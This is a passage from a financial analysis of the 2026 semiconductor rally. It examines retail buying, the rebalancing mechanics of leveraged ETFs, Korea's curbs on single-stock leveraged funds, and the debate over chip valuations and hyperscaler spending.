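US retail investors joined the chip rally late. In the week before 7 April, close to the market's low, they were net sellers of shares and options on Citadel Securities' platform. That had happened only 18 times since January 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Sees Retail Exodus Setting Stage for S&P Run* (2026). They then largely sat out the April rally.

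Retail investors returned in May, when their purchases of technology shares reached the highest level in a year, according to JPMorgan data cited by Advisor Perspectives. Their purchases of hardware shares were the second-largest on record, with memory makers such as Micron and Sandisk among the favourites. By then the SOX had gained 60% in six weeks. The exchange operator MEMX also found that retail trading in May centred on AI infrastructure, led by Intel, Nvidia and AMD. Some of the money went into leveraged funds.

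Korean households bought much more relative to the size of their market. By late June, their net purchases, including those through ETFs, had reached about $80 billion and absorbed most of the $95 billion that foreigners withdrew.

According to 赵's summary of their June note, JPMorgan's Korea strategists described the foreign selling as involuntary and disagreed with the common worry that figures like these show well-informed investors selling to naive ones. More than 90% of the foreign selling was in Samsung and SK Hynix. Many emerging-market funds limit how much of their money they can put into one company, and these two had grown so much that the funds had to keep selling as the shares rose.

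If they were right, the foreign sales are weak evidence that the shares were overpriced. The same limits could even help in a downturn, because if the two shares fell further than the rest of a fund's holdings, they would drop below the limit and the fund could stop selling. But households now owned many more shares that they had bought at high prices, and no such rule had made them sell as prices rose.

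### Retail investors as buyers after a fall

In the first half of 2026, US retail investors bought about 3.5 times their average daily amount on days when the S&P 500 fell and about 1.5 times on days when it rose, according to Citadel Securities. Their largest day of net buying on record was 12 June, a week after the first big fall in chip shares, though it is unknown how much of that money went into chip companies. Earlier in the year, Vanda Research, which tracks retail trading, had described investors as "conditioned to buy weakness". Finance Magnates (2026) reports Vanda's suggestion that this might act as an informal floor under prices.

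Citadel Securities thought retail investors had plenty of money left to invest. Cash made up 8% of US households' financial assets, the highest proportion in more than three decades, and the firm expected retail investors to keep buying when prices fell unless the VIX rose above 30. But Citadel Securities earns money from their trading, and households with a lot of cash don't necessarily want to buy chip shares.

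The steady buying probably made brief falls shallower. It could also encourage other investors, such as hedge funds and margin borrowers, to take more risk if they came to rely on retail investors to buy whatever they needed to sell. *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* cites research by Eaton and colleagues, who used outages at the retail broker Robinhood as a natural experiment. They concluded that concentrated retail trading destabilises the shares retail investors like most.

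Retail demand is not dependable in a long decline. Heavy buying by retail investors did not stop the technology crash of 2000. In 2026, retail investors bought shares on days when prices fell through much of March, but after several weeks of declines they too became net sellers, just before the rally began.

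## Leveraged funds that buy after rises and sell after falls

Outsiders can seldom tell whether option dealers are steadying share prices or destabilising them. Leveraged ETFs, the subject of Cembalest's last two charts, are much easier to predict, because anyone who knows a fund's assets and its leverage multiple can work out roughly how much it will have to buy or sell at the end of the day.

### The daily rebalancing trade

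Suppose a fund promises twice the daily return of a chip index and has $50 billion of assets. It needs $100 billion of exposure to the index, which it can get from shares, futures and swaps (contracts in which a bank pays the fund the return on a share or an index). If the index falls 10%, the fund loses $10 billion, which reduces its exposure to $90 billion and its assets to $40 billion. It now needs only $80 billion of exposure to deliver twice the next day's return, so it has to sell $10 billion.

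The same steps work for any fund. If its assets are *A* and its multiple is *L*, it starts the day with exposure of *L* × *A*. After a return of *r*:

exposure it has = L × A × (1 + r)

exposure it needs = L × A × (1 + L × r)

The trade is the difference between the two:

trade = L × (L − 1) × A × r

A negative result is a sale. An inverse fund, which gains when the index falls, has a negative multiple and holds a short position. These are the trades for five funds that each have $50 billion of assets before a 10% fall:

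| Multiple | Assets after the fall | Exposure it has | Exposure it needs | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary index fund) | $45bn | $45bn | $45bn | none |
| 2 | $40bn | $90bn | $80bn | sells $10bn |
| 3 | $35bn | $135bn | $105bn | sells $30bn |
| −1 | $55bn | −$45bn | −$55bn | sells $10bn |
| −2 | $60bn | −$90bn | −$120bn | sells $30bn |

Inverse funds also sell after a fall. They have made money, so they have more capital, but the value of their short position has shrunk along with the index, so they have to short more to restore the multiple. Because *L* × (*L* − 1) is positive for every multiple above 1 or below 0, all these funds buy after a rise and sell after a fall. Inverse funds therefore add to the trades of the other leveraged funds, even though their investors are betting the opposite way.

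A hedge fund that may hold no more than twice its capital would have to sell the same proportion of its shares after a 10% fall. But it could choose to stay well below its limit, and it wouldn't have to buy anything after a rise. A leveraged ETF has to buy after rises and sell after falls, usually near the close, because it promises a multiple of each day's close-to-close return.

The funds' sales also lower the price, which forces them to sell more. If every $10 billion of sales pushed the index down by 1%, the twofold fund would sell $11.1 billion and turn a 10% fall into one of about 11.1%. If buyers were so scarce that every $10 billion of sales pushed the index down by 5%, the 10% fall would double to 20%.

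### Losses in a choppy market

Daily rebalancing also costs long-term investors money. Asia Business Daily's *Hana Asset Management Lists Two New Single-Stock Leveraged ETFs* gives the example of a share that falls 10% one day and rises 11.11% the next, returning to its starting price. A $100 investment in a twofold leveraged fund would be worth $80 after the first day and $97.78 after the second.

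The missing $2.22 comes from the rebalancing trade. The fall reduces the fund's exposure from $200 to $180, and the fund then sells $20 of it. The share rises 11.11% the next day, so that $20 would have earned $2.22. If the share had risen first and then fallen, the fund would have bought after the rise and lost money on the added exposure.

The loss grows quickly as leverage increases. In an example from Funds Society, an investment news site, an index falls 10% and then rises 10%. An ordinary fund goes from $100 to $99, while a fund with threefold leverage goes from $100 to $91.

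Over longer periods, if volatility is steady and the fund rebalances often, its value is approximately:

final value ÷ starting value = (final share price ÷ starting share price)^L × e^(−½ × L × (L − 1) × volatility² × time)

The last term is the cost of rebalancing, and it contains the same factor, *L* × (*L* − 1), as the trade. For a share with a volatility of 72%, as in the earlier option example, a twofold fund would lose about 4% in a month and 40% in a year if the share ended where it began. Fees and interest on the borrowed exposure would add to these losses.

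A steady rise has the opposite effect. Two gains of 10% lift a share by 21% and a twofold fund by 44%, more than twice as much. Investors who had owned such funds only during the spring rally could easily have thought that daily rebalancing worked in their favour.

### What Cembalest's two charts measure

The first chart shows total assets in leveraged ETFs on a scale that ends at $200 billion, but Cembalest gives no figure for the last point. In late June, Funds Society reported that leveraged ETFs linked to technology or chips held nearly $190 billion. Some of these funds are tied to a single company, such as an almost $8 billion fund with twofold leverage on the memory maker Micron.

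Even without new money from investors, a twofold leveraged fund's assets roughly quadruple if the share it tracks doubles in a long series of small, steady rises. Hedge funds' chip exposure grew for a similar reason, but the effect is stronger for leveraged funds because they buy more as prices rise.

The claim of a fivefold rise since early 2024 is based on the second chart, from Morgan Stanley. Cembalest labels it "market impact", but it estimates the dollar value of shares the funds must trade when the S&P 500 moves by 1%, not how far those trades move prices. According to its notes, the chart covers twofold leveraged funds on single chip companies and threefold leveraged funds on chip indices, in stock markets worldwide. The notes don't mention inverse funds, which would add to the total.

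Chip shares usually move more than the S&P 500, so Morgan Stanley adjusts for beta, the typical percentage move in a share when the market moves by 1%:

trade per 1% move in the S&P 500 = L × (L − 1) × A × beta × 1%

For a threefold chip fund with $20 billion in assets and a beta of 2, the result is $2.4 billion. The measure can therefore rise even if assets don't grow, either because chip shares become more sensitive to the market or because money moves from twofold to threefold funds. It also assumes that chip shares keep their usual relationship to the S&P 500. If they fall 10% while the rest of the market barely moves, the funds have to sell far more than the chart would suggest.

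The fivefold rise in the dollar value of the trades also overstates the change, because chip shares had become more valuable. The SOX rose from about 5,000 in March 2024 to about 12,400 in mid-May 2026, or roughly 2.5 times as high, so the trades had only about doubled relative to the value of chip shares. Even $10 billion, the end of the chart's scale, is less than 1% of an average day's trading in US shares in May. But the funds' trades are concentrated in a few companies and mostly come late in the day, when other investors have little time to respond.

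### Korean funds on a single share

Funds that double the daily return of Samsung Electronics or SK Hynix first appeared in Hong Kong in 2025. By late June 2026, the largest SK Hynix fund there (stock code 7709) had $16 billion in assets, according to Funds Society. By the formula, a 10% fall in SK Hynix shares would force that fund to sell $3.2 billion of exposure.

Korean investors could buy the Hong Kong funds but had no equivalent at home. The Financial Services Commission, Korea's financial regulator, said in *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026) that it wanted to offer one with stronger investor protection. It changed the rules on 28 April, and the first funds began trading in Seoul on 27 May, less than four weeks before the KOSPI's record close. Each company had seven twofold ETFs and, according to the Korean news site Digital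 Today, one fund that returned minus two times the stock's daily move.

Cembalest's two charts end in May, so they show little or nothing of these funds. Retail investors had bought a net total of about 9 trillion won ($6 billion) of them by late June, according to Financial News (2026). Lee Chan-jin heads the Financial Supervisory Service, which oversees brokers and funds. On 22 June, the day of the record close, he said, "It is true that we prepared this in a hurry". He regretted not trying harder to stop the launch. *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered* (Jun, 2026) reports that Lee told parliament in October that officials had sped up their reviews to meet the Commission's timetable.

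The Commission says the Seoul funds absorbed some of the demand for foreign ones. Even if they did, much of that demand remained. Lee (2026), in *Korea's leveraged chip ETFs struggle to bring investors home*, reports that leveraged products made up 21 of the 50 US-listed securities that Koreans bought most heavily between 2 June and 1 July, up from seven a month earlier.

JPMorgan's Korea strategists estimated that leveraged ETFs on Korean assets held $50 billion at their peak in late June. Relative to stock market size, this was about four times the US level, according to 李 in *摩根大通：韩股去杠杆过程已过半，KOSPI仍看到12500点*. The total includes funds listed abroad and funds on whole indices, and most of the growth came from rising prices, according to 赵. The Seoul single-share funds were probably a fairly small part of the total.

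If all $50 billion was in twofold funds, a 1% move in the shares they held would require $1 billion of trades. This fits the strategists' estimate of a "gamma imbalance" of more than $1 billion. On 23 June, when the KOSPI lost nearly 10%, the funds would have had to sell almost $10 billion if their holdings fell as much as the index and no new money came in. Brokers' forced sales of unpaid purchases came to about $0.3 billion over three trading days in early June. Leveraged funds were therefore potentially a much larger source of automatic selling than investors who had borrowed to buy shares.

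The funds got most of their exposure from index futures, and some from shares and options. Selling futures puts downward pressure on share prices because, when a future becomes cheaper than the shares, traders can profit by buying the future and selling the shares. A bank that has sold a fund a swap usually owns the shares as a hedge, and sells some when the fund reduces its exposure.

The strategists also noted that the VKOSPI, which measures the volatility implied by Korean index options, was nearly five times as high as the VIX, its US counterpart. The two are normally about equal. According to 赵, leveraged funds bought options as protection against a crash, which made options more expensive and could have contributed directly to the high VKOSPI.

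But a ratio of five doesn't separate the funds' effect from that of investors changing their minds about memory chips. The KOSPI is also much less diversified than the S&P 500, and memory shares had become extremely volatile everywhere. Concentration can't be the whole explanation, though, because Samsung alone was already a large part of the Korean index when the ratio was normal.

### Whether rebalancing moves closing prices

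Minder Cheng and Ananth Madhavan set out the rebalancing formula in *The Dynamics of Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Funds* (2009). They estimated that the funds' trades would equal about 17% of all orders to trade at the closing price after a 1% move in the US market, and about half after a 5% move. Trades of that size could be large enough to affect prices, but the estimates don't measure how much they did.

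Later studies did find an effect. Tugkan Tuzun, a Federal Reserve economist, estimated in *Are Leveraged and Inverse ETFs the New Portfolio Insurers?* (2013) that a 1% rise in broad US indices led the funds to buy about $1 billion of shares. He found that their trades moved share prices and made them more volatile. The title refers to portfolio insurance, a strategy of automatically selling as the market falls that contributed to the crash of October 1987. Pauline Shum and colleagues found in *Intraday Share Price Volatility and Leveraged ETF Rebalancing* (2016) that prices were more volatile at the end of the day when potential rebalancing was large compared with total trading.

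A large fall before the afternoon makes leveraged funds sell, but it also makes option dealers adjust their hedges and frightened investors get out before the close. Any of them could cause a volatile last half-hour. A fall at the close that reversed the next morning would be a better sign of rebalancing, much as the rebound of August 2007 pointed to forced selling.

Ivan Ivanov and Stephen Lenkey make a different objection in *Do Leveraged ETFs Really Amplify Late-Day Returns and Volatility?* (2018). The formula assumes that no money enters or leaves the fund that day. When it does, the fund has to add or remove exposure for the new or departing investors as well:

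trade = L × (L − 1) × A × r + L × net inflow

A twofold fund with $50 billion of assets has to sell $10 billion after a 10% fall if investors neither add nor withdraw money. If they add $2 billion that day, it has to sell only $6 billion, and if they add $5 billion, it doesn't have to sell anything. Ivanov and Lenkey found that investors tend to add money after falls and withdraw it after rises, which substantially reduces rebalancing on days with large price moves. If investors withdraw money after a fall, however, the fund has to sell more.

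In October 2026, Korean retail investors behaved much as this research would predict. *'급등락' 레버리지 ETF, 개미 널뛰기⋯변동성 규제 안갯속* (윤, 2026) reports that they bought a net 305 billion won of the 14 twofold funds between 1 and 27 October, most heavily on two volatile days in the middle of the month. On 28 October, when Samsung rose 9% and SK Hynix 11%, they sold a net 95 billion won of the same funds.

These sales probably offset only part of the funds' rebalancing. With a rise of about 10%, they would have offset all of it only if the 14 funds had combined assets of less than about 1 trillion won. Retail purchases also don't translate exactly into inflows, because an investor who buys units from another investor puts no new money into the fund. A purchase makes the fund add exposure only if it leads to new units being created.

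Many people in the market were more confident about the effect than the research justifies. In a mid-2026 commentary, the fund manager AXA IM said that feedback loops caused by leverage were becoming a dominant source of volatility in parts of the chip sector. Semafor reported that leveraged ETFs had worsened the swings in Korea, which then spilled over into US trading, but neither it nor AXA IM estimated the size of the effect.

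In July JPMorgan's Korea strategists also blamed leveraged ETFs and brokers' limits on swaps for worsening the market's fall, and played down margin loans. The sums involved support their view that leveraged ETFs mattered more than margin loans. But the strategists were also defending a KOSPI forecast of 12,500, which is easier to reconcile with a fall caused by forced selling than with one caused by weaker prospects for memory chips.

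Most of the research covers US funds tied to indices of hundreds of companies. A given amount of selling should move prices more in Korea, where the funds were four times as large relative to the market and concentrated in two companies. The case for a significant effect is therefore strong, although it relies more on the size of the trades than on direct measurement of prices.

### Korea's limits on the funds

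When the Seoul funds opened, investors had to deposit 10 million won and take two hours of online courses. According to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of Launch of 2x Leveraged ETF for Samsung Electronics*, the authorities also planned to bar people from buying the funds with margin loans, because the funds were already leveraged.

The Financial Services Commission announced much stricter rules on 16 July. It brought some of them forward eight days later in *FSC Announces Early Implementation of Strengthened Deposit Requirement for Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026), and added details in *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026).

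| Subject | Earlier rule | New rule | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New single-share leveraged funds | Allowed | No new listings for the time being, including inverse funds | 16 July |
| Advertising of existing funds | Allowed | Banned | 16 July |
| Minimum deposit | 10 million won | 30 million won | 31 July, moved up from about 5 August |
| What counts towards the deposit | Cash and 70% of the value of shares, bonds and most ETFs | Cash only | 31 July, moved up from about 19 August |
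| Preparation for new investors | Two hours of courses | Three hours of courses, plus mock trading for an hour a day on five trading days | Mock trading from 19 August |
| Permitted gap between a Seoul fund's market price and the value of its holdings | 3% | 2% | 19 August |
| Minimum trade in Seoul | 1 unit | 20 units | Planned for November |

Investors must have the deposit in their accounts as cash whenever they buy, even if they already hold the funds and want to buy more. Unlike the deposit in a margin account, it is not security for a loan. Brokers can no longer lower it for clients with three months' experience. The Commission also stopped investors from using the proceeds of other share sales to qualify on the day of the sale. The money now counts only when it arrives, two trading days later.

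The deposit and training rules also apply when Koreans buy single-share leveraged funds listed abroad, so they can't avoid the rules by switching to Hong Kong. But the Commission can't stop foreign exchanges from listing new funds on Samsung or SK Hynix, or foreign investors from buying them. Korean lawmakers pointed out at hearings on 29 July that Hong Kong had not listed such funds on its own companies, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026).

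Trading in the funds fell 94%, from 12.4 trillion won on 30 July to 0.7 trillion on 11 August. The starting date makes the fall look larger, because 30 July was the last day before the deposit rule and came in the middle of a market rout. But the drop lasted, and figures that the Financial Supervisory Service gave parliament in October also show a fall of more than 90% after the rules took effect (박, 2026, *단일종목 레버리지 거래대금 93% 급감···투자자 손익은 여전히 '깜깜이'*).

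How much the funds must rebalance depends on their assets and the day's return, not directly on how much their units trade, so a fund whose units never change hands still has to sell after a fall. The rules reduce rebalancing only if they make the funds smaller, which at first requires more selling. Investors withdrew a net 1.4 trillion won between 4 and 10 August, so twofold funds would have had to sell about 2.8 trillion won of exposure.

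The deposit rule also restricts buying but not selling. If Ivanov and Lenkey are right, people who buy leveraged funds after a fall reduce the amount the funds have to sell, and the rule keeps many of these buyers out. The Commission may therefore have made the funds somewhat more destabilising for their size, but less dangerous overall because they are smaller. The rule is probably still worthwhile, since the smaller investors it excludes are those who can least afford the losses.

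On 30 July the fund industry's association said that managers would spread their rebalancing through the day and into after-hours trading, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Investment Industry Launches Voluntary Measures for Stable Single-Stock Leverage*. This should reduce the pressure on closing prices, but managers will still have to sell about the same amount in total. A manager who trades at noon also has to guess the day's final return, so the fund may miss its promised multiple.

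The 20-unit minimum still had no start date on 29 October, 윤 reports. One obstacle was that investors with fewer than 20 units would be unable to sell in normal trading. Edaily's *20좌 안 되면 못 파나”…단일종목 레버리지 ‘단주 출구’ 만든다* (2026) describes a plan to let them sell after hours at the closing price for a limited period. The rule is meant to bring the cost of a minimum purchase closer to that of the underlying share, but at 29 October prices, 20 units of the largest asset manager's SK Hynix fund would have cost about 149,000 won, compared with 1,526,000 won for one SK Hynix share.

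On 29 July the finance ministry also promised to cap the share of an investor's portfolio held in leveraged funds and to raise trading costs, without saying by how much. It wanted emergency powers too, modelled partly on Hong Kong's "flexible leverage" regime. If these powers let funds lower their multiple from 2 to 1.5, *L* × (*L* − 1) would fall from 2 to 0.75, cutting each day's rebalancing by more than 60%. The funds would first have to sell a quarter of their exposure, so the best time to lower the multiple would be before a crash.

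## Chip makers' profits and the dispute over whether prices were too high

Cembalest's charts leave out earnings, so they can't show whether chip shares cost too much. To judge that, investors usually start with the price-earnings ratio (P/E), the share price divided by a year's earnings per share. A share that costs $100 and earns $5 has a P/E of 20. A trailing P/E uses the past year's earnings, and a forward P/E uses analysts' forecasts for the next 12 months.

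### Valuations in March 2000 and June 2026

Technology shares were much cheaper relative to expected profits in 2026 than at the top of the dot-com boom. Yardeni QuickTakes' *A Bubble In Bubbles?* (2026) puts the sector's forward P/E at 22.2 in early July, compared with a peak of 55.0 just before the crash of 2000. The S&P 500's forward P/E was 20.4, compared with 25.0 in 2000. Investors in 2026 paid about 9% more for a dollar of expected technology profits than for a dollar of the whole index's expected profits, whereas in 2000 they paid more than twice as much.

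Profits already earned are a tougher test of share prices than forecasts, which can be far too high in a boom, and the sector passes this test too. According to Stockopedia's *US tech stocks' market dominance reaches new heights and presents new risks*, technology companies made up 39.4% of the S&P 500's value in June 2026, compared with about 35% in March 2000. But they also earned more than a quarter of its profits, almost twice their share in 2000. Their share of the index's value was therefore about 1.5 times their share of its profits, down from about 2.6 times in 2000.

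Chip shares are harder to state precisely because estimates for 2026 vary a lot. The table adds figures from J.P. Morgan Asset Management, Advisor Perspectives and Benzinga's *Semiconductor Stocks' Worst Slump in Over a Year*.

| Group of shares | Date in 2026 | Forward P/E | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 chip makers | Early July | 18.4 | Yardeni QuickTakes |
| US chip makers | June | 22 | J.P. Morgan Asset Management |
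| SOX | End of June | 26 | Advisor Perspectives |
| SOXX fund | Late June | Above 32 | Benzinga |
| SOXX fund | Mid-July | 24.7 | Benzinga |

Much of the spread comes from how each group weights its members. Nvidia, at 18 times forward earnings, dominates any group weighted by market value. The SOX limits the weight of its largest members, which gives more weight to companies such as Intel, at 100 times, and Arm, at more than 140. Weighting can't explain why two baskets as similar as the SOX and the SOXX fund differ by six points. The data suppliers probably use different forecasts, or average them differently.

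The discrepancy matters because the best-known defence of the rally relies on the lower figure. Benzinga (2026) reports that Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya called the rise "earnings-led" in late May. Arya put the SOX's forward P/E at 25.6, about the same as at New Year. If the ratio was still only 26 at the end of June, when the index was up 94% for the year, expected earnings must have nearly doubled as well. If it was above 32 at the peak, investors may have been paying up to a quarter more for each dollar of expected profit than in January.

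Forward earnings also rise as time passes. In January the next 12 months were all in 2026, but by the end of June half of them were in 2027. Analysts expected chip makers' profits to grow by 49% in 2027, so this shift would raise forward earnings by about a quarter even if analysts left their forecasts unchanged.

### The case that companies had earned their prices

Analysts had become more optimistic, though, and for good reason. Inside Retail's *Why semiconductor stocks are suddenly flashing warning signs* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide chip revenue would rise 64% in 2026, to $1.3 trillion. Profits rise faster than revenue in a shortage, because a factory costs about as much to run whether its chips sell for $10 or $20. By June, analysts expected US chip makers' earnings to grow 98% in 2026, more than five times as fast as those of the hyperscalers, the big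 cloud companies that buy most AI chips.

Between January and June, analysts raised their 2026 earnings forecasts by 89% for Asian chip companies, compared with 22% for American and 17% for European ones, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Goldman Sachs' *Korea's Stock Market Is Forecast to Set Fresh Highs* (2026) predicted earnings growth of 300% for the Korean market as a whole, the most in any Asian market since the 1999 recovery from the region's financial crisis.

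These figures come from the UK edition of J.P. Morgan Asset Management's mid-year outlook, which was more positive about chip shares than Cembalest was. Its strategists call valuations "a reason to remain constructive", because US chip shares had become cheaper relative to expected earnings over the past year, and their forward price-to-earnings ratio was only one point above the S&P 500's. They also argue that investors tend to buy everything in the late stages of a bubble, but were still distinguishing sharply between AI companies. Over the year to 8 June, Alphabet, the best-performing hyperscaler, beat Meta, the worst, by 125 percentage points.

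JPMorgan's Korea strategists went much further. According to The Investor, their 25 June note raised the KOSPI target to 12,500, gave an optimistic case of 15,000, and advised clients to hold as much of the Korean market as their own rules allowed.

The strategists argue, 赵 reports, that demand for memory will outrun supply and the makers will keep their high margins as long as the hyperscalers' capital spending grows faster than spending on chip-making equipment. They thought that Samsung and SK Hynix could easily pay more than $350 billion in direct taxes over the next three years. At a tax rate of around 25%, that would require profits of about $1.4 trillion.

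The targets deserve less weight than the argument. According to Yang's *JPMorgan hikes Kospi bull case target to 10,000 on memory boom*, the base case was 7,000 in late April and 9,000 on 11 May. Within two months it had risen 79% from its late-April level, while the index was also climbing steeply. Strategists who raise a target after each rally may be responding to better profits or just to higher prices. The pessimistic case of 8,000 was also surprisingly mild, at only 12% below the record close of 22 June. The KOSPI had just lost nearly 10% in a day.

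JPMorgan was not alone in its optimism. Goldman Sachs had a target of 12,000 by then and Morgan Stanley one of 10,500.

### Why memory shares can look cheap at the top

At the end of June, Micron, the largest US memory maker, traded at about eight times forward earnings after its share price had quadrupled in six months. By mid-July the multiple had fallen to 6.8, compared with a long-run average of 16.8. A multiple this low can be a sign that investors expect a memory maker's profits to collapse, though at most companies it would mean the shares were a bargain.

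Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, so their price depends mainly on supply and demand. In a shortage, the price jumps and makers order new factories, which take years to build. When the factories open, often at about the same time, the shortage becomes a glut. Investors know this pattern, so they start to sell while profits are still rising.

Take a company that makes 100 million chips a year at a cost of $8 each:

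| Year | Price per chip | Profit | Market value | P/E | Market value ÷ average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $200m | $4bn | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | $16 | $800m | $10bn | 12.5 | 21 |
| 3 | $18 | $1,000m | $7bn | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | $7 | −$100m | $4bn | none | 8 |

Someone who buys in year 3 because a P/E of 7 looks cheap loses 43% by year 4, while buying in year 1 makes 150% in a year, even though the P/E of 20 looks expensive. Dividing the company's value by its average profit over the four years, $475 million, correctly shows that the shares are most expensive in year 2 and cheapest in years 1 and 4.

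The example also shows a weakness in J.P. Morgan Asset Management's outlook. The strategists divided the P/E by the earnings growth that companies had already achieved, to answer the objection that analysts' forecasts were unrealistic. US chip makers scored lower, and so looked cheaper, than the other groups involved in building AI. But in the example this ratio is lowest in year 2, when the share price peaks. It is 0.04 that year (12.5 divided by growth of 300%) and 0.28 in year 3. Real profits are better evidence than forecasts that the boom was genuine, but they are no more reliable for judging whether it would last.

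Optimists reply that AI has broken the old cycle. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix alone has 62% of the market, according to Teh's *Micron at 6x earnings*. Three suppliers can avoid overbuilding more easily than a dozen could. But chip makers were still seeking money for new capacity. SK Hynix was seeking $29.4 billion from a US share listing, and CXMT, its Chinese rival, had filed to raise almost $10 billion in Shanghai. Greenwood and colleagues found that new share issues were more common in run-ups that ended in a crash.

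In *This US AI winner has been unstoppable. Is it time to sell?*, Morningstar's analysts accepted most of the optimists' account but still found Micron's shares too expensive. They expected memory prices to keep rising into 2027 and peak by 2028, with a steep downturn in 2029. They valued Micron at $455 a share, less than half its market price. Most other analysts disagreed, and their average target in mid-July was about $1,317.

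### Price-to-sales ratios and the weight of chip shares in indices

In *What Were You Thinking?*, thierryvonarvy calculates that companies worth more than ten times their annual sales made up 51% of the S&P 500's value. Cembalest gives no such figure. The title comes from Scott McNealy, who ran the computer maker Sun Microsystems and asked in 2002 what investors had been thinking when they paid ten times sales for Sun. To earn their money back in ten years, they would have needed all of Sun's revenue, leaving nothing for costs, taxes or research.

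Some chip companies' price-to-sales ratios had passed their dot-com records. MarketBeat's *Applied Materials Stock Looks Pricey* reports that Applied Materials, which makes machines used in chip factories, reached its highest ratio ever in June, after its shares gained more than 50% in a month.

Whether ten times sales is absurd depends on how much of its sales a company keeps:

price-to-sales ratio = P/E × profit margin

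A company priced at ten times sales has a P/E of 100 if its profit margin is 10%, but only 20 if its margin is 50%. Analysts expected chip makers in the S&P 500 to have a record margin of 50.3% over the next year, according to Yardeni QuickTakes, so a P/E of 18.4 meant a price of about 9.3 times expected sales.

In mid-2026 the weight of chip shares in global indices was about six times their share of revenue, so their price-to-sales ratio was about six times the average. If a typical company has a margin of 10% and chip makers have one of 50%, chip makers will be worth five times as much per dollar of sales at the same P/E. Most of the gap therefore reflects high margins, and it is alarming only if those margins are temporary.

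Chip makers' shares may well be more expensive than their price-to-earnings ratios suggest, because boom-time profit margins may not last. If a company's margin fell from 50% to 25% and its sales stayed the same, its profits would halve. At the same share price, a stock that had looked cheap at 18.4 times earnings would then trade at 36.8 times. Price-to-sales ratios are crude, but they avoid this problem because they don't depend on profit margins.

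Yardeni QuickTakes, which rejects the comparison with 2000, suggests that any bubble might be in analysts' margin forecasts rather than share prices. Analysts also expected technology companies' profits to grow by 43.5% a year over the next three to five years. At that rate, profits would roughly triple in three years and grow roughly sixfold in five.

### The customers who pay for the chips

Chip makers' margins add to their customers' costs, and a few hyperscalers account for much of the demand. J.P. Morgan Asset Management puts planned capital spending by five US companies at $697 billion for 2026, up $173 billion since the start of the year. According to Fortune (2026), JPMorgan credit analysts Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum expected spending of more than $1.1 trillion in 2027 and described early returns on the investment as positive.

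The hyperscalers were running out of spare cash. Their capital spending took 33% of the cash from their operations in 2023 and an estimated 93% in 2026. If it grows faster than their income, they will have to borrow, issue shares or draw on savings to cover the difference. In July Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) since going public, according to Chase's *Is it all one big AI trade?* (2026). UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade* reports that Meta's free cash flow fell by 91% and its shares lost 7.5%. Both companies nevertheless kept spending.

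Chip makers need this spending to keep rising. If the hyperscalers spent $700 billion a year indefinitely, chip makers would have excellent sales but little growth, and forecasts of a 49% rise in profits would be far too high. NewEdge Wealth's *Can't Stop* takes its title from this dependence.

### Jason Hunter's comparison with 1999

Jason Hunter, a JPMorgan strategist who studies price charts, thought investors should watch the customers' share prices. In a note of 1 July, he compared the gap between hardware makers' and hyperscalers' shares with the market of 1999, when shares of communications equipment makers soared while those of companies spending heavily on networks fell. investingLive's *JPMorgan sees dot-com era warning as AI hardware stocks diverge from spenders* (2026) reports that he saw a risk of an autumn setback if the hyperscalers' shares did not recover over the summer.

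When investors doubt that a chip maker's customer will profit from its spending, they sell the customer's shares. This makes it more expensive for the customer to raise money and puts pressure on its managers to spend less, so its suppliers lose orders. If the suppliers' shares are still rising, one of the two groups of investors is probably wrong. In a podcast on 22 July, Cembalest compared the situation to a train whose carriages were running faster than its engine, according to JRJ's *摩根大通警告：市场正重演1990年剧本分化，未来几周至关重要！* (2026). By then an ETF of seven large technology companies had gained only about 1.5% for the year, while the SOX was still up more than 70%.

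Other JPMorgan strategists agreed that the gap could not last but were less worried about how it would close. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *摩通:晶片股極端跑贏表現難持續* (2026), they thought hyperscalers and AI developers would most likely catch up by earning more from AI. In their gloomier scenario, high chip prices would hurt these customers until they cut spending, which would hurt the chip makers.

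The comparison with 1999 has a serious weakness as evidence. On 1 July Hunter treated the widening gap as a warning. By 22 July the SOX had fallen about 20% from its high, the hyperscalers had recovered somewhat and the gap was narrowing. That should have been reassuring, but his new note pointed out that the gap had also narrowed in the second quarter of 2000, at the top of the market. *卖芯片的在赚钱，用芯片的在亏钱！* (卜, 2026) reports that Hunter found the optimistic and pessimistic readings equally defensible. If both a widening and a narrowing gap can precede a crash, the gap is not much use for predicting one, and the comparison also rests on a single precedent.

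Hunter's price levels were more testable. He wrote that unless the SOX climbed back above 12,769 to 13,333, it might drop to between 9,975 and 10,554, or 28–32% below its June high. He thought a fall to the lower range would be a chance to buy.

### Rotation and narrow breadth

Optimists thought investors in July were simply moving money from one sector to another, which traders call rotation. There was good evidence for this view. By late July the SOX had lost nearly 24% in about a month, while health-care shares had gained about 9% and financial shares about 5%, according to Chase (2026). In August J.P. Morgan Private Bank noted that shares of chip makers and hyperscalers were moving together again, which it took as a sign that investors had become more comfortable with the spending.

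Rotation explains why the wider market held up, but it doesn't show that chip shares had been fairly priced, because investors also rotate when they decide chip shares are too expensive and buy bank shares instead.

It did ease another of Cembalest's concerns, that few shares were taking part in the rise. A common way to measure this breadth is to compare an ordinary index with one that gives every company the same weight. If one company makes up 40% of an index and gains 20%, while the other nine each lose 2%, the ordinary index rises 6.8% but the equal-weighted one rises only 0.2%.

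In mid-May the S&P 500 was near a record, but barely half of its members were trading above their 50-day average price. Chip and memory companies had supplied 70% of the $5.1 trillion in value the index had added since New Year. Gupta and Roberts (2026) report in *Is the momentum trade over?* that by early June a basket of large US companies unrelated to AI had gained 3.5% for the year, while a basket linked to AI data centres had gained 47%.

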